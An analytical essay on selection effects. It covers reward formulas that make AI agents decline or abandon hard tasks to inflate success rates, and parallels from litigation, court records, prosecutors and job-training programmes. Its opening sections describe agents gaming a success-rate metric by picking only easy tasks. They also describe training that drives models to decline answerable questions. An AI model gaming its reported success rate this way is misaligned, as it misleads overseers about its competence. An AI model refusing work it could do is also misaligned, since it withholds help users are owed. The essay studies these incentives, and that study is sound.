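If every task is a little different, the agent keeps dropping tasks. With chances of success spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an agent that attempts everything averages 50%. Dropping everything below 50% raises the average to 75%. The tasks between 50% and 75% then lower the average, and dropping them raises it to 87.5%. The agent does best by attempting only its easiest task. The skill part does little to counter this, because improving by one percentage point on every attempted task raises the average by one point, whether there are a hundred such tasks or one.

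A trainer can accidentally create this incentive by dropping declined tasks from the training data and scoring each attempt by its result minus the average for all attempts. Attempts at harder-than-average tasks then get negative scores on average, so training makes them rarer. This effect disappears if the algorithm compares attempts only with other attempts at the same task, as DeepSeek's does.

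An agent paid for the number of its successes should instead attempt every task that isn't impossible, because each attempt adds its probability of success, *p*, to the expected total. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if an exam gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They found that nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined are graded this way. They think this is one reason models keep making confident false statements.

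If the reward counts successes and each attempt costs *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of a success, the agent should attempt a task only if its chance of success *p* is above *c*. By the same logic, a plaintiff with a $100,000 claim and trial costs of $10,000 would sue whenever the chance of winning was above 10%, if the defendant never offered to settle.

Limited time matters more. Suppose agent A can make only 60 attempts but may skip as many tasks as it likes without penalty. It would complete about 42 tasks if it took them as they came, and 54 if it waited for easy ones. When the number of attempts is fixed, the number of successes is the success rate multiplied by a constant, so rewarding the number of successes also encourages the agent to choose easy tasks. A reward per success encourages an agent to attempt every task only if attempting one doesn't prevent it from attempting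 another.

### Penalties for failure and payments for declining

A penalty for failure gives the agent a reason to attempt some tasks and decline others. If the reward is 1 for a success, −*L* for a failure and 0 for declining, an attempt with probability *p* of success has an expected reward of *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). If the reward is instead 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and *r* for declining, attempting has the higher expected reward only if *p* is greater than *r*.

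| Reward formula | Success | Failure | Declining | Attempt if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Raises the average | Lowers the average | Not counted | The current average |
| Count of successes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count with a cost per attempt | 1 − *c* | −*c* | 0 | *c* |
| Penalty for failure | 1 | −*L* | 0 | *L* / (1 + *L*) |
| Payment for declining | 1 | 0 | *r* | *r* |

The last three give the same incentive in different units. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%. Adding 3 to all three payoffs and dividing by 4 gives 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and 0.75 for declining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a 75% threshold to language models in both ways, and also uses penalties of 1 and 4 for thresholds of 50% and 80%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The two versions differ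 for an agent that declines everything. It earns nothing under the penalty, but when declining is rewarded it earns 0.75 per task offered and so gains from every extra task it can't do.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every attempt also makes it easier to compare agents. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) subtract the threshold, so the average reward per task offered is the attempt rate × (the observed success rate − the threshold). Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second gives 72 correct answers per 100 questions, against about 5 for the first. By Terven and colleagues' formula, the second model gets a higher average reward if the threshold is below about 89%, which corresponds to a penalty of 8.4,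 and the first does if it is above that.

Under a penalty, the choice of tasks also depends on ability. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is one third. Agent A should therefore attempt the hard tasks, where its chance of success is 40%, and agent B should decline them because its chance is 20%. A then scores 70 − 15 = 55 on average and B scores 51 − 4.5 = 46.5, so the abler agent scores higher, which it didn't under the success rate.

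The most common version in research on language models gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *TIAR* that this sets the threshold at 50% for every question. They derive an alternative in which declining earns 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, so declining earns more on questions the model usually gets wrong. The threshold stays at 50%, because an attempt has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 1 − 2*p* only when *p* is above one half. However, the gap between attempting and declining doubles, which makes the incentive stronger.

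When the training algorithm compares answers within a group, the larger reward for declining, which is meant to influence the choice part, also weakens the skill part. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four declines. If declining earns nothing, the correct answer gets a normalized score of about +1.9. If each decline earns 0.5, as Pan and colleagues' formula implies here, the group average rises and the correct answer's score falls to about +1.3. Pan and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the scores of declines after normalization.

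### Why training can miss the threshold

The thresholds describe what an agent should do if it knows its chances of success and maximizes its expected reward. Terven and colleagues point out that a scoring rule gives an agent an incentive but not knowledge of its chances. With a penalty of 3, an agent that believes it has an 80% chance of success will attempt the task. If its real chance is 60%, it loses 0.6 per attempt on average.

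The formula also has to affect the agent's decisions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial systems that look up documents before answering, with a penalty of 4, but doesn't tell the providers about the rule, so the scores show whether the systems happen to behave as if they had an 80% threshold. Telling an agent about an incentive may not be enough to change its behavior either. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found that wording about incentives in a prompt had no detectable effect on two models' verified success, though the experiment measured how well the models did, not which tasks they chose.

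Even when training uses the penalty, the algorithm can cancel its effect. If all 16 answers in one of DeepSeek's groups are attempts, changing the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −3 leaves every score unchanged, because normalization removes the effect of adding a constant to the rewards or rescaling them. The model gets no push towards declining until it declines at least once.

A different problem arises when the model declines 15 times out of 16. If its single attempt succeeds, the score is +3.9 (the square root of 15), and if it fails, the score is −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then favors attempting whenever the chance of success is above 50%, as Che and colleagues show. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold should be 82%, so training encourages attempts that lose points on average when the chance of success is between 50% and 82%.

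Che and colleagues also show how a penalty can make an agent decline tasks it should attempt. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 20%, with a penalty of 4.5. An attempt is worth +0.45 on the easier tasks and −3.4 on the harder ones, so an agent that can tell them apart should attempt only the easier half. But the average attempt is worth about −1.5, so if the agent's decisions all depend on one general willingness to attempt tasks, training lowers that willingness for every task. Che and colleagues prove that under these conditions a model can drift towards declining everything if its decisions depend on a signal that has a limited range and is shared across all tasks. In their experiments, models stopped answering questions they could still get right.

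### Settling for a certain result

Suppose an agent can either settle for a guaranteed reward *s* or try to finish a task for a reward of 1. If trying carries a penalty *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent should settle when *s* is greater than *p* − *c*. For example, a coding agent that would earn 0.5 for fixing half of a bug, and would incur a further penalty of 0.1 for attempting the full fix, should continue only if its chance of completing the fix is above 60%.

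Priest and Klein's litigants make the same comparison, which, as Klerman and Lee note, assumes that they are risk-neutral. People often aren't, and would accept a certain payoff smaller than the expected value of a gamble. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so the assumption fits a trained agent better, at least as a description of what training rewards.

A defendant who recognizes a strong case offers the plaintiff more to settle, but the coding agent gets 0.5 for its partial fix however close it is to a full one. It therefore settles the tasks it would probably fail and finishes the ones it would probably complete, like the informed plaintiffs who all receive the same offer in Shavell's example. If the record counts only finished tasks, each increase in *s* removes the remaining tasks with the lowest chance of success, so the observed success rate rises. If the record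 counts partial results as full successes, the agent should settle every time, because settling guarantees a reward of 1 and an attempt can't earn more.

### Abandoning a task midway

An agent learns more about its chances of success as it works. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study language models that can stop partway through a solution and collect a reward *r*. Under their rule, the model stops as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below *r*. If a correct final answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, that expected reward is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

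Suppose an agent starts 100 tasks and would succeed at 60 if it finished them all. Partway through, it abandons 35 that are going badly, of which 30 would have failed and 5 would have succeeded. It finishes the other 65 and succeeds at 55. If abandoned tasks leave no record, its observed success rate rises from 60% to 85%, while its successes fall from 60 to 55.

Whether abandoning the 35 tasks benefits the agent depends on the formula. If the reward is the success rate, the agent gains 25 percentage points. If it is the number of successes, with nothing subtracted, the agent loses 5. With a penalty for failure and no reward for stopping, abandoning the tasks avoids 30 penalties and gives up 5 successes, so it benefits the agent if the penalty is greater than 1/6. With a reward *r* for stopping and no penalty, it benefits the agent if *r* is greater than 1/7, the share of the abandoned tasks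 that would have succeeded.

Abandoning the tasks is also better for the user, despite the 5 lost successes, if finishing each one would have cost more than that same seventh of what a success is worth. The observed success rate is 85% either way, so we can't tell from it whether the agent was right to stop.

Davidov and colleagues report a more extreme case. Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, solved 16% of a set of competition mathematics problems. With their method set to abandon 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, but the number of correct answers per 100 problems fell from 16 to about 6.

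An agent that stops as soon as the odds look poor may also stop too early, because a struggling attempt can recover. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success and would earn 0.5 for stopping. Under the rule, it should stop. But suppose the next test will show that its chance is either 80% or zero, with equal probability. If it runs the test, then continues at 80% and stops at zero, it earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Waiting is worthwhile unless running the test reduces the reward by more than 0.15. Davidov and colleagues account for this "option value of waiting" when they compare their rule with stopping at a fixed point, and show that a rule that waits can do better if attempts often recover.

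### Equal success rates and unequal competence

Two agents can have the same observed success rate because one is less able but more selective. Agent C's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the reference tasks, and it attempts those above 60%. Agent D's are spread evenly from 0% to 90%, and it attempts those above 70%. Both succeed on an average of 80% of the tasks they attempt. They should use these thresholds if C earns 0.6 for declining a task and D earns 0.7.

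| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Range of success probabilities | 0% to 100% | 0% to 90% |
| Attempts tasks above | 60% | 70% |
| Attempt rate | 40% | 22% |
| Observed success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Competence | 50% | 45% |
| Tasks completed, out of 100 | 32 | 18 |

C and D both succeed at 80% of the tasks they attempt, because C attempts tasks with a 60% to 100% chance of success and D attempts those with a 70% to 90% chance. If D earned 0.6 for declining, as C does, it would attempt a third of the tasks and its observed success rate would drop to 75%.

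Giving every agent the same threshold reveals the difference between C and D, but it doesn't reveal every difference in competence. Suppose a third agent has the same chance of success as C on every task where C's chance is above 60%, and would fail all the others. Under the same formula, it attempts the same 40% of tasks as C and succeeds at 80% of them. Its competence is only 32%, against C's 50%, because it would do worse on the tasks that neither agent attempts.

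## Court records that test the models

Most tests of the litigation models use only decided cases, because nobody knows how most settled disputes would have ended at trial. A few researchers have found ways to judge the merits of settled disputes too, and their studies give the most direct evidence on whether trials are a fair sample of all disputes.

### Medical errors and trials

David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried, and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Klerman and Lee, who call this perhaps the best test of selection, report that 10% of the claims involving an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one. At those rates, if half of all claims involved an error, only about 30% of the claims tried would.

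This is strong evidence that trials aren't a random sample, but it doesn't show which model is right. A malpractice verdict can damage a doctor's reputation, so doctors may have more at stake than patients and settle the cases they expect to lose. Doctors also tend to know more about what happened, and models with better-informed defendants predict the same pattern. Claims that avoid trial may also have been dropped rather than settled, so the figures are better evidence about trials than about settlements.

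### Verdicts in settled cases

In thirteenth-century England, victims or their relatives prosecuted much of the crime themselves and could settle with the accused. Royal judges came to each county every few years to hold trials. From 1239, they usually sent the accused to a jury even if the two sides had settled. They did not need a prosecutor because the jurors were local men who reported what they already knew. Trying these settled cases was like making an agent attempt the tasks it had declined.

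*The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* (Klerman, 2012) describes the case of John son of Benedict, who accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him. They settled, and John told the judges he didn't want to prosecute. The jurors reported the settlement, but also that Ivo had struck John on the head with a hatchet, carried him off by boat and framed him for theft. Ivo had to pay the king 40 marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

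Klerman found 240 cases from 1239 to 1263 with a recorded verdict and a clear record of whether the prosecutor had dropped the case, settled it or taken it to trial:

| What the prosecutor did | Cases | Innocent | Partly guilty | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped the case | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |

"Partly guilty" means guilty of a lesser offense or of only some of the charges. (Klerman and Lee's 2025 review gives 82% for the litigated cases and 37% for the settled ones, which is the wrong way round. The same review later mentions the study's low win rate at trial, which fits the original figures.)

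Prosecutors dropped weak cases and settled strong ones, and the two effects partly canceled out. Juries found the accused guilty as charged in 45% of all 240 cases, only 8 percentage points more than in the litigated cases. Leaving out the dropped cases raises the overall rate to 52% and the gap to 15 points. The size of a selection effect therefore depends on which cases we include in the reference set.

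Both main explanations also fit these figures. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, while a successful prosecutor received no money, so defendants probably had more to lose. They may also have been better informed, because they had usually been present at the events and, like the jurors, tended to be of higher social status. Klerman calls it "somewhat disappointing" that the data can't distinguish between the two models.

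The biggest weakness is missing verdicts. Of 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no recorded verdict. If all 68 defendants were innocent, the share guilty as charged would fall from 82% to 38%, and the difference from litigated cases would disappear. Klerman thinks this is unlikely because clerks recorded many innocent verdicts in dropped cases. Judges may not have asked for a verdict when they were already going to fine the defendant for settling.

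Jurors might also have assumed that anyone who settled was guilty. Klerman replies that this would be rational only if guilty defendants were more likely to settle, but that isn't decisive, because jurors can be wrong. He adds that jurors of the time often acquitted defendants they thought the law treated too harshly, and that judges were stricter about settlement than the public was. If a settlement influenced jurors' verdicts, it probably did so in the defendant's favor.

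### Settlements and awards in New York

Researchers can also study settled disputes by looking at how much money changed hands. In Manhattan and the Bronx, lawyers who work for a share of their client's winnings must file a confidential statement when a case ends, even if the client gets nothing. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, obtained a court order to study the statements from 2004 to 2013. They found that 84% of cases settled, and settled and litigated cases had almost the same average recovery after accounting for the risk of losing at trial.

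The statements also separate settled cases from abandoned ones, which ordinary court records often don't do. According to Helland and colleagues, the common belief that 95% of cases settle comes partly from a misreading of a study of car insurance claims from the 1960s. Only 4% of those claims reached trial, but another 32% ended with neither a trial nor a payment, so 64% settled.

In another paper, Helland and colleagues compared the distribution of settlements with the distribution of trial awards, after multiplying each award by the overall chance of winning. The two distributions were very similar, which suggests that selection effects may be small or nonexistent in these cases.

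The asymmetric-information models, by contrast, predict a large gap between settlements and average trial recoveries. In the earlier example with informed defendants, the strong disputes settle for $90,000 each and the weak ones bring in an average of $20,000 at trial. With informed plaintiffs, settlements are $10,000 each and trials bring in an average of $80,000. The New York data contain no gap like either of these.

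Equal averages are easier to reconcile with Priest and Klein's model. If trials are close cases and settlements are an even mix of near-certain wins and near-certain losses, both groups can have the same average value. The similar distributions make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out, because a settlement amount depends on both the strength of the claim and the size of the damages. A $50,000 settlement could come from a strong claim for a minor injury or a weak claim for a serious one.

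Leandra Lederman's 1999 study of tax cases found a different kind of selection, in which cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial, as Klerman and Lee report. The Landes-Posner-Gould condition predicts this if trial costs don't rise in proportion to the stakes. If the two sides' combined costs are $20,000, their estimates must differ by 0.2 to cause a trial over $100,000, but only by 0.02 to cause one over $1 million. But Lederman couldn't compare the merits of tried and settled cases, because the settled cases had no verdicts. The tried cases may have been larger without being stronger or weaker.

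### What a win rate can test

Klerman's theft cases show how misleading it can be to look only at trials. Juries found the accused guilty in 56% of the litigated ones. If defendants had more at stake, Priest and Klein's model predicts a figure below 50%, so a researcher without the other verdicts would have counted this against the model. But juries also found 75% of the settled defendants guilty, which means that the litigated cases were weaker than the settled ones, as the model predicts. (The number of cases is small.)

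Many researchers have tested the prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials, and Klerman and Lee find that nearly all of them reject it. These results are weak evidence against Priest and Klein's model, because the prediction assumes that both sides have equal stakes and that very few disputes go to trial. Testing Priest and Klein's weaker claim, the fifty-percent bias hypothesis, requires knowing how the settled disputes would have ended. Even a win rate of exactly 50% would be weak evidence for their model, since Shavell's model can produce any rate.

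The change in the win rate as trials become rarer can help to distinguish the two explanations, which a single win rate can't do. The rate moves towards 50% in the earlier bell-curve example, but it should move towards 0% or 100% when one side is much better informed.

*The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1993) compared trial rates and win rates across case types and judges. According to Klerman and Lee, plaintiffs won very close to half of trials where the trial rate was low, around 10%, but their win rate was often far from half where the trial rate was high. Klerman and Lee consider this evidence for Priest and Klein's limit.

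Waldfogel also fitted the model to data on individual judges to estimate how much each side had at stake and how predictable cases were, which courts don't record. The results implied that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property cases, that defendants had more at stake in tort cases (claims for injury or other harm), and that tort cases were the least predictable. These estimates depend on the model being right, so they can't also count as evidence for it.

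In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) tested the same relationship on about half a million observations from Taiwanese courts. Fewer than 25% of cases there settle, many litigants have no lawyer, and the two sides have to exchange less evidence than in the United States. The Taiwanese data also include consistent figures for the amount in dispute, which American data often lack. Chang and Hubbard found support for the 50% prediction and rejected the hypothesis that win rates move away from 50% as trials become rare.

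They describe this evidence as strongly suggestive but not conclusive. It counts against models in which only one side has private information, but not against those in which both do. The evidence is how the win rate changes with the trial rate, and it doesn't show that Taiwanese courts are near the limit. Klerman and Lee think it implausible that courts with so few settlements could be. The comparison across trial rates can also mislead, because groups of cases with few trials may differ from the others in their stakes and costs, not only in how accurately the parties predict verdicts.

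### Unequal stakes and recessions

In 1996, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested whether unequal stakes explain why win rates differ from 50%. They compared many types of case and found that plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often when defendants had more at stake. Klerman and Lee call this borderline significant, because chance would produce such a result 5% to 10% of the time. Most of the other explanations that Kessler and colleagues tested, including differences in information and disputes about the amount of damages, had significant explanatory power.

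Studies like this usually have to infer the stakes from the type of case. A malpractice suit probably threatens a doctor's reputation, but some doctors have much more to lose than others, and such a rough measure tends to make a real effect look smaller. The weak result is therefore only mild evidence against Priest and Klein's prediction.

Peter Siegelman and John Donohue used recessions to test Priest and Klein's claim that the quality of cases can't be inferred from win rates. A worker who loses a job in a recession has more trouble finding another, so the worker has more reason to sue, even with a weak case. If selection were strong enough, the additional weak cases would settle and the win rate at trial would stay the same. Siegelman and Donohue found that the win rate fell in employment discrimination cases. Klerman and Lee conclude that selection is only partial, and know of no other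 direct test of Priest and Klein's claim.

This design's strength is that recessions start outside the courts, so the change in the mix of cases doesn't come from a change in the law. But workers who lose their jobs in a recession also stay unemployed for longer, which may increase damages, so weaker cases may not explain the whole fall.

### The fall in American win rates

In 1985, plaintiffs won almost 70% of the cases that federal courts decided in favor of one side or the other. By 1995, they won about 30%. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, calculate that plaintiffs would have won about 570,000 more cases by mid-2017 if the win rate had stayed at its peak and nothing else had changed. (Their figures include decisions without a trial.)

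Lahav and Siegelman attribute about 60% of the fall to a change in the mix of cases, because plaintiffs were filing more of the kinds of suits they seldom win. That leaves about 14 percentage points unexplained. Lahav and Siegelman consider other possibilities, including that plaintiffs brought weaker cases of each kind, defendants fought harder or judges became less sympathetic. They find that the most obvious explanations fit neither the data nor the assumption that litigants behave rationally.

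A ten-year decline is puzzling because, even if judges had become less sympathetic, lawyers had plenty of time to adjust which cases they filed and settled. Lahav and Siegelman say that researchers can't identify the cause from win rates and the number of suits, and need more detailed records of judges, settlements and rulings on motions.

### Cheaper filing and weaker claims

The models so far start with an existing dispute and predict whether it will go to trial. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1996) studies the earlier choice of whether to sue at all. Fewer than 10% of people harmed by medical malpractice or defective products take legal action. A lawsuit costs money, takes time and causes stress, and people for whom these burdens are lighter will find weaker claims worth filing.

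The plaintiff in the earlier example, with a $100,000 claim and costs of $10,000, should sue if the chance of winning is above 10%. If a lawsuit costs someone else the equivalent of only $1,000, that person's threshold is 1%. If the chances of winning potential claims are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average chance is 55% for suits filed at the higher cost and 50.5% for those filed at the lower cost. People with lower costs therefore file more suits and win a smaller share of them.

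Eisenberg and Farber assume that these costs vary more among individuals than among corporations, which have to consider their profits. Individuals who sue should therefore tend to have unusually low costs. In data on more than 200,000 federal lawsuits from 1986 to 1994, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often and won less often than corporate ones. However, whether the plaintiff is an individual or a corporation is only a proxy for the cost of suing, and the two groups also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of disputes they have.

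AI chatbots reduce one of these costs by drafting the complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases filed since late 2007. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and has been 16.9% since, reaching 22.3% in the summer of 2025. Their suits rose from an average of 4,152 per quarter to 6,423, while suits by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly. The increase remains after adjusting for the court, the type of case and the pandemic, but the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it.

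Cohen-Sasson then looked for signs of AI in 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a broad category called "other statutory" cases. The method combines three signs: sentences of similar length, words that AI uses unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also score highly, so the increase is the useful figure. Among complaints that weren't written on a standard form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points.

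The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. But among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant had answered the complaint. Plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases with a clear judgment for one side, and 28 of the 333 unflagged ones. There are too few of these cases to show a difference in win rates.

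One explanation is weaker case selection. If drafting a complaint takes less effort, people may file claims they would once have dropped. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, against 70% of the unflagged ones, so frequent litigants don't account for the pattern. Cohen-Sasson offers two other explanations. AI may add citations without the specific facts a court requires, or it may agree too readily with users and make them overconfident.

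The study can't separate these explanations. If AI writes worse complaints, the same claims would have done better without it. If AI leads people to file weaker claims, many of the dismissed claims would never have reached court without it. Experts could help by rating the merits of a sample of claims, as experts did for Studdert and Mello. Many recent cases are also still open, so quick dismissals are overrepresented among those that have ended.

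A higher dismissal rate doesn't mean that plaintiffs as a group are worse off. Cohen-Sasson points out that more filings can produce more wins even if each suit is no more likely to succeed. Suits by people without lawyers rose by 55%, so they would produce more wins unless their success rate fell by more than about a third.

### Predicting cases before they end

Another way to estimate the merits of settled disputes is to forecast their outcomes while the cases are still open. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. At each new filing, their model used only what was on record at the time to estimate the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. The most useful input was how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases.

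The model was right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common outcome. It gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% at only about one filing in twenty, and those forecasts were right at least 95% of the time. Extra information about the facts, judges and lawyers improved the forecasts for fairly clear cases but did little for the hardest ones.

Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the forecast, which is 0 if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest filings to 0.88 for the latest, but it hardly changed among cases of the same length. The clear cases ended early, so the late filings came mostly from cases that had been uncertain from the start. An agent's unfinished tasks could seem to get harder over time for the same reason, even if no single task became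 more difficult.

One result conflicts with Priest and Klein's model, in which clear cases are the most likely to settle. About a quarter of the filings with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half for cases with low to middling uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least predictable cases. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases end without the two-sided bargaining that the models assume, because a defendant who is sure to lose may not respond to the suit and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim.

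Some of the pattern comes from the measure itself. Settlement is one of the three outcomes, so a case that is very likely to settle counts as predictable, and a maximally uncertain forecast must give settlement a probability of one third. The forecasts also don't measure how much the two sides disagree, which causes trials in Priest and Klein's model. This may be why Lera and colleagues find tort cases the easiest to predict, while Waldfogel inferred that they were the most uncertain. Waldfogel estimated the parties' uncertainty in cases that reach trial, whereas Lera and colleagues forecast the outcomes of all filed cases from the public record.

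Some settlements are also missing from the count. If the parties settle privately and the court record shows only a dismissal, the case appears in Lera and colleagues' data as a loss for the plaintiff, so some of the apparent losses are cases in which the defendant paid.

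## Prosecutors, training programmes and surgeons judged by their results

Court records show that the cases people litigate to judgment differ from the rest. But nobody rewards litigants for a high win rate, so the records can't show whether a reward would change which cases they pursue. Prosecutors, job-training centers and heart surgeons have some choice over whom they prosecute, train or operate on, and voters, governments or patients judge them by how often they succeed.

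### Prosecutors and conviction rates

A prosecutor's conviction rate is the number of convictions divided by the number of cases prosecuted, so it leaves out every suspect the prosecutor let go. In most American states voters elect the chief prosecutors, and Munir writes that opponents in these elections attack incumbents' conviction rates. One candidate in Indiana claimed a personal rate of 98%, as Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2000) note in *Why Is the Japanese Conviction Rate So High?*

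Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer (2009), in *Convictions versus conviction rates*, warn that any system based on the conviction rate instead of the number of convictions is open to abuse, because prosecutors can raise the rate by charging only the surest cases. The two measures also lead to different uses of extra money. Suppose a prosecutor tries 10 cases a month and wins 9. With twice the budget, she could prepare the same 10 more thoroughly and win 9.7 on average, or add 10 weaker cases and win 7 of them, for 16 convictions in total. The first choice gives a conviction rate of 97% and the second 80%. Rasmusen and colleagues don't treat either choice as wrong in itself, since more cases and better-prepared cases can both be good for the public.

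They tested their model on American county crime statistics and a survey of all state prosecutors. Offices with larger budgets had slightly lower conviction rates, but after adjusting for other differences, larger budgets were associated with more prosecutions and higher conviction rates. The working-paper version, Ramseyer, Rasmusen and Raghav's (2009) *Convictions versus Conviction Rates*, looked at prosecution rates instead of the number of prosecutions, and found that they varied little with the budget. It also found lower conviction rates where prosecutors brought more cases, as one would expect if they start with the strongest. Because these comparisons are between offices with different budgets and caseloads, not different rewards, they suggest that prosecutors choose cases by strength but don't show that caring about the conviction rate makes them choosier.

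An approaching election is closer to a change in the prosecutor's reward. McCannon reports that in North Carolina, trials become more common as a prosecutor's election approaches, especially if the race is contested. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory, in which prosecutors avoid risky trials to protect a good record. Voters may also reward prosecutors for looking tough.

### Japan's 99.9%

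Japanese courts convicted 49,598 of 49,643 defendants in 1994. Ramseyer and Rasmusen compare Japan with the United States, using figures from the mid-1990s:

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted, all criminal cases | 99.9% | 85% (federal courts) |
| Convicted, contested cases | 98.8% | 77% (federal trials) |
| Arrests per prosecutor per year, without traffic offenses | 700 | 480 |
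| Share of people arrested for murder who are prosecuted | 43% | About 75% |
| Prosecutions per 100 murders | 60 | 54 |

The 77% excludes cases that ended in dismissal. Counting those as failures lowers it to 31%, so even this comparison depends on which cases are in the denominator. In *Symposium on Making Sense of the Carlos Ghosn Case*, Aronson considers the famous 99% misleading, because in both countries most cases end without a contested trial and the rest have high conviction rates.

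Japanese prosecutors have a reason to avoid losing, because the Ministry of Justice moves them to a new post every two years and an acquittal can mean a worse one. But the ministry also considers how many people they convict and how well they handle individual cases, and Ramseyer and Rasmusen think prosecutors choose the surest cases mainly because there are too few prosecutors. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible but has time for only a few cases will take the ones most likely to succeed, like the agent with a limited number of attempts in the earlier example. In 1995, prosecutors charged 17.5% of the people arrested for Criminal Code offenses.

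A larger budget wouldn't necessarily lower the conviction rate. If the remaining cases are much weaker, or if extra preparation keeps improving the existing ones, a prosecutor does better to spend the money on cases already under way. In Japan, Ramseyer and Rasmusen expect that more money would go into weaker cases and lower the conviction rate. Professional judges heard all the cases there, without juries, so more preparation achieved little once a prosecutor had set out the facts.

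The murder figures fit Ramseyer and Rasmusen's account but don't prove it. According to the Ministry of Justice, about two thirds of the murder cases that prosecutors dropped lacked adequate suspicion against the person arrested. Ramseyer and Rasmusen take this to mean that prosecutors ran out of time before they got to the weak cases, but it could equally mean that prosecutors would have dropped those cases whatever their budget.

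Another possible explanation is that judges convict almost anyone they are asked to. Muraoka, interviewed in *Harsh Judgment*, blames prosecutors' power over the courts and judges' fear of them. Ramseyer and Rasmusen followed the careers of 321 judges who published criminal opinions in 1976 or 1979. A typical judge could expect to spend 23% of the next decade in branch offices, the least desirable posts, compared with 37% for a judge who had acquitted a defendant while sitting alone.

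The judges whose careers suffered after an acquittal had mostly ruled against the government in political cases or interpreted a statute in a way their superiors may have thought wrong, so the penalty may not have been for acquitting itself. By Ramseyer and Rasmusen's reading, none of these judges had decided that the prosecutors had the wrong person. Two judges who acquitted defendants of tax fraud on the facts spent no time in branch offices. This is some evidence against a bias in ordinary cases, but it can't rule one out, because only about 5% of the judges in the sample had acquitted anyone while sitting alone, and the evidence rests on a handful of careers.

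Dropping a weak case can be the right decision, because it spares a possibly innocent person a trial and frees the prosecutor for a case with better evidence. Ramseyer and Rasmusen add that charging only the strongest cases can still deter crime, as long as criminals can't tell beforehand whether theirs will be one of them. This condition probably fails for crimes that are usually hard to prove. Munir reports that prosecutors in Alachua County, Florida, dropped almost half of sexual battery cases between 2015 and 2018. The victims in those cases got no verdict, and a potential offender could learn from the pattern that such cases are often dropped.

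In Japan, commissions of 11 citizens could review a prosecutor's decision not to charge, though their recommendations weren't binding at the time. They reviewed about 77,000 of 22 million such decisions from 1949 to 1989 and recommended charges in roughly 7% of the cases they reviewed. Prosecutors reversed their decision in about a fifth of those, or around 1,100 cases in forty years.

### Training centers and the people they admitted

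The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, or JTPA, created a federal training program for poor Americans. More than 600 local centers ran it, with wide discretion over whom to admit and how to train them. According to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002), a center that met its targets for trainees' employment and wages could gain as much as 20% to 30% on top of its regular budget. Staff couldn't take the money as a bonus, but they could spend it more freely than the rest of the budget. States could adjust the targets for local conditions and the kinds of people each center served.

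The targets measured how trainees did after the program, not how much the program had helped them. Suppose training would raise one applicant's chance of finding work from 80% to 85% and another's from 20% to 45%. Admitting the first applicant raises the center's employment rate more, although the second would gain five times as much from training. Heckman and colleagues use the term "cream skimming" for choosing people who will help a center meet short-run targets over those who would benefit most in the long run.

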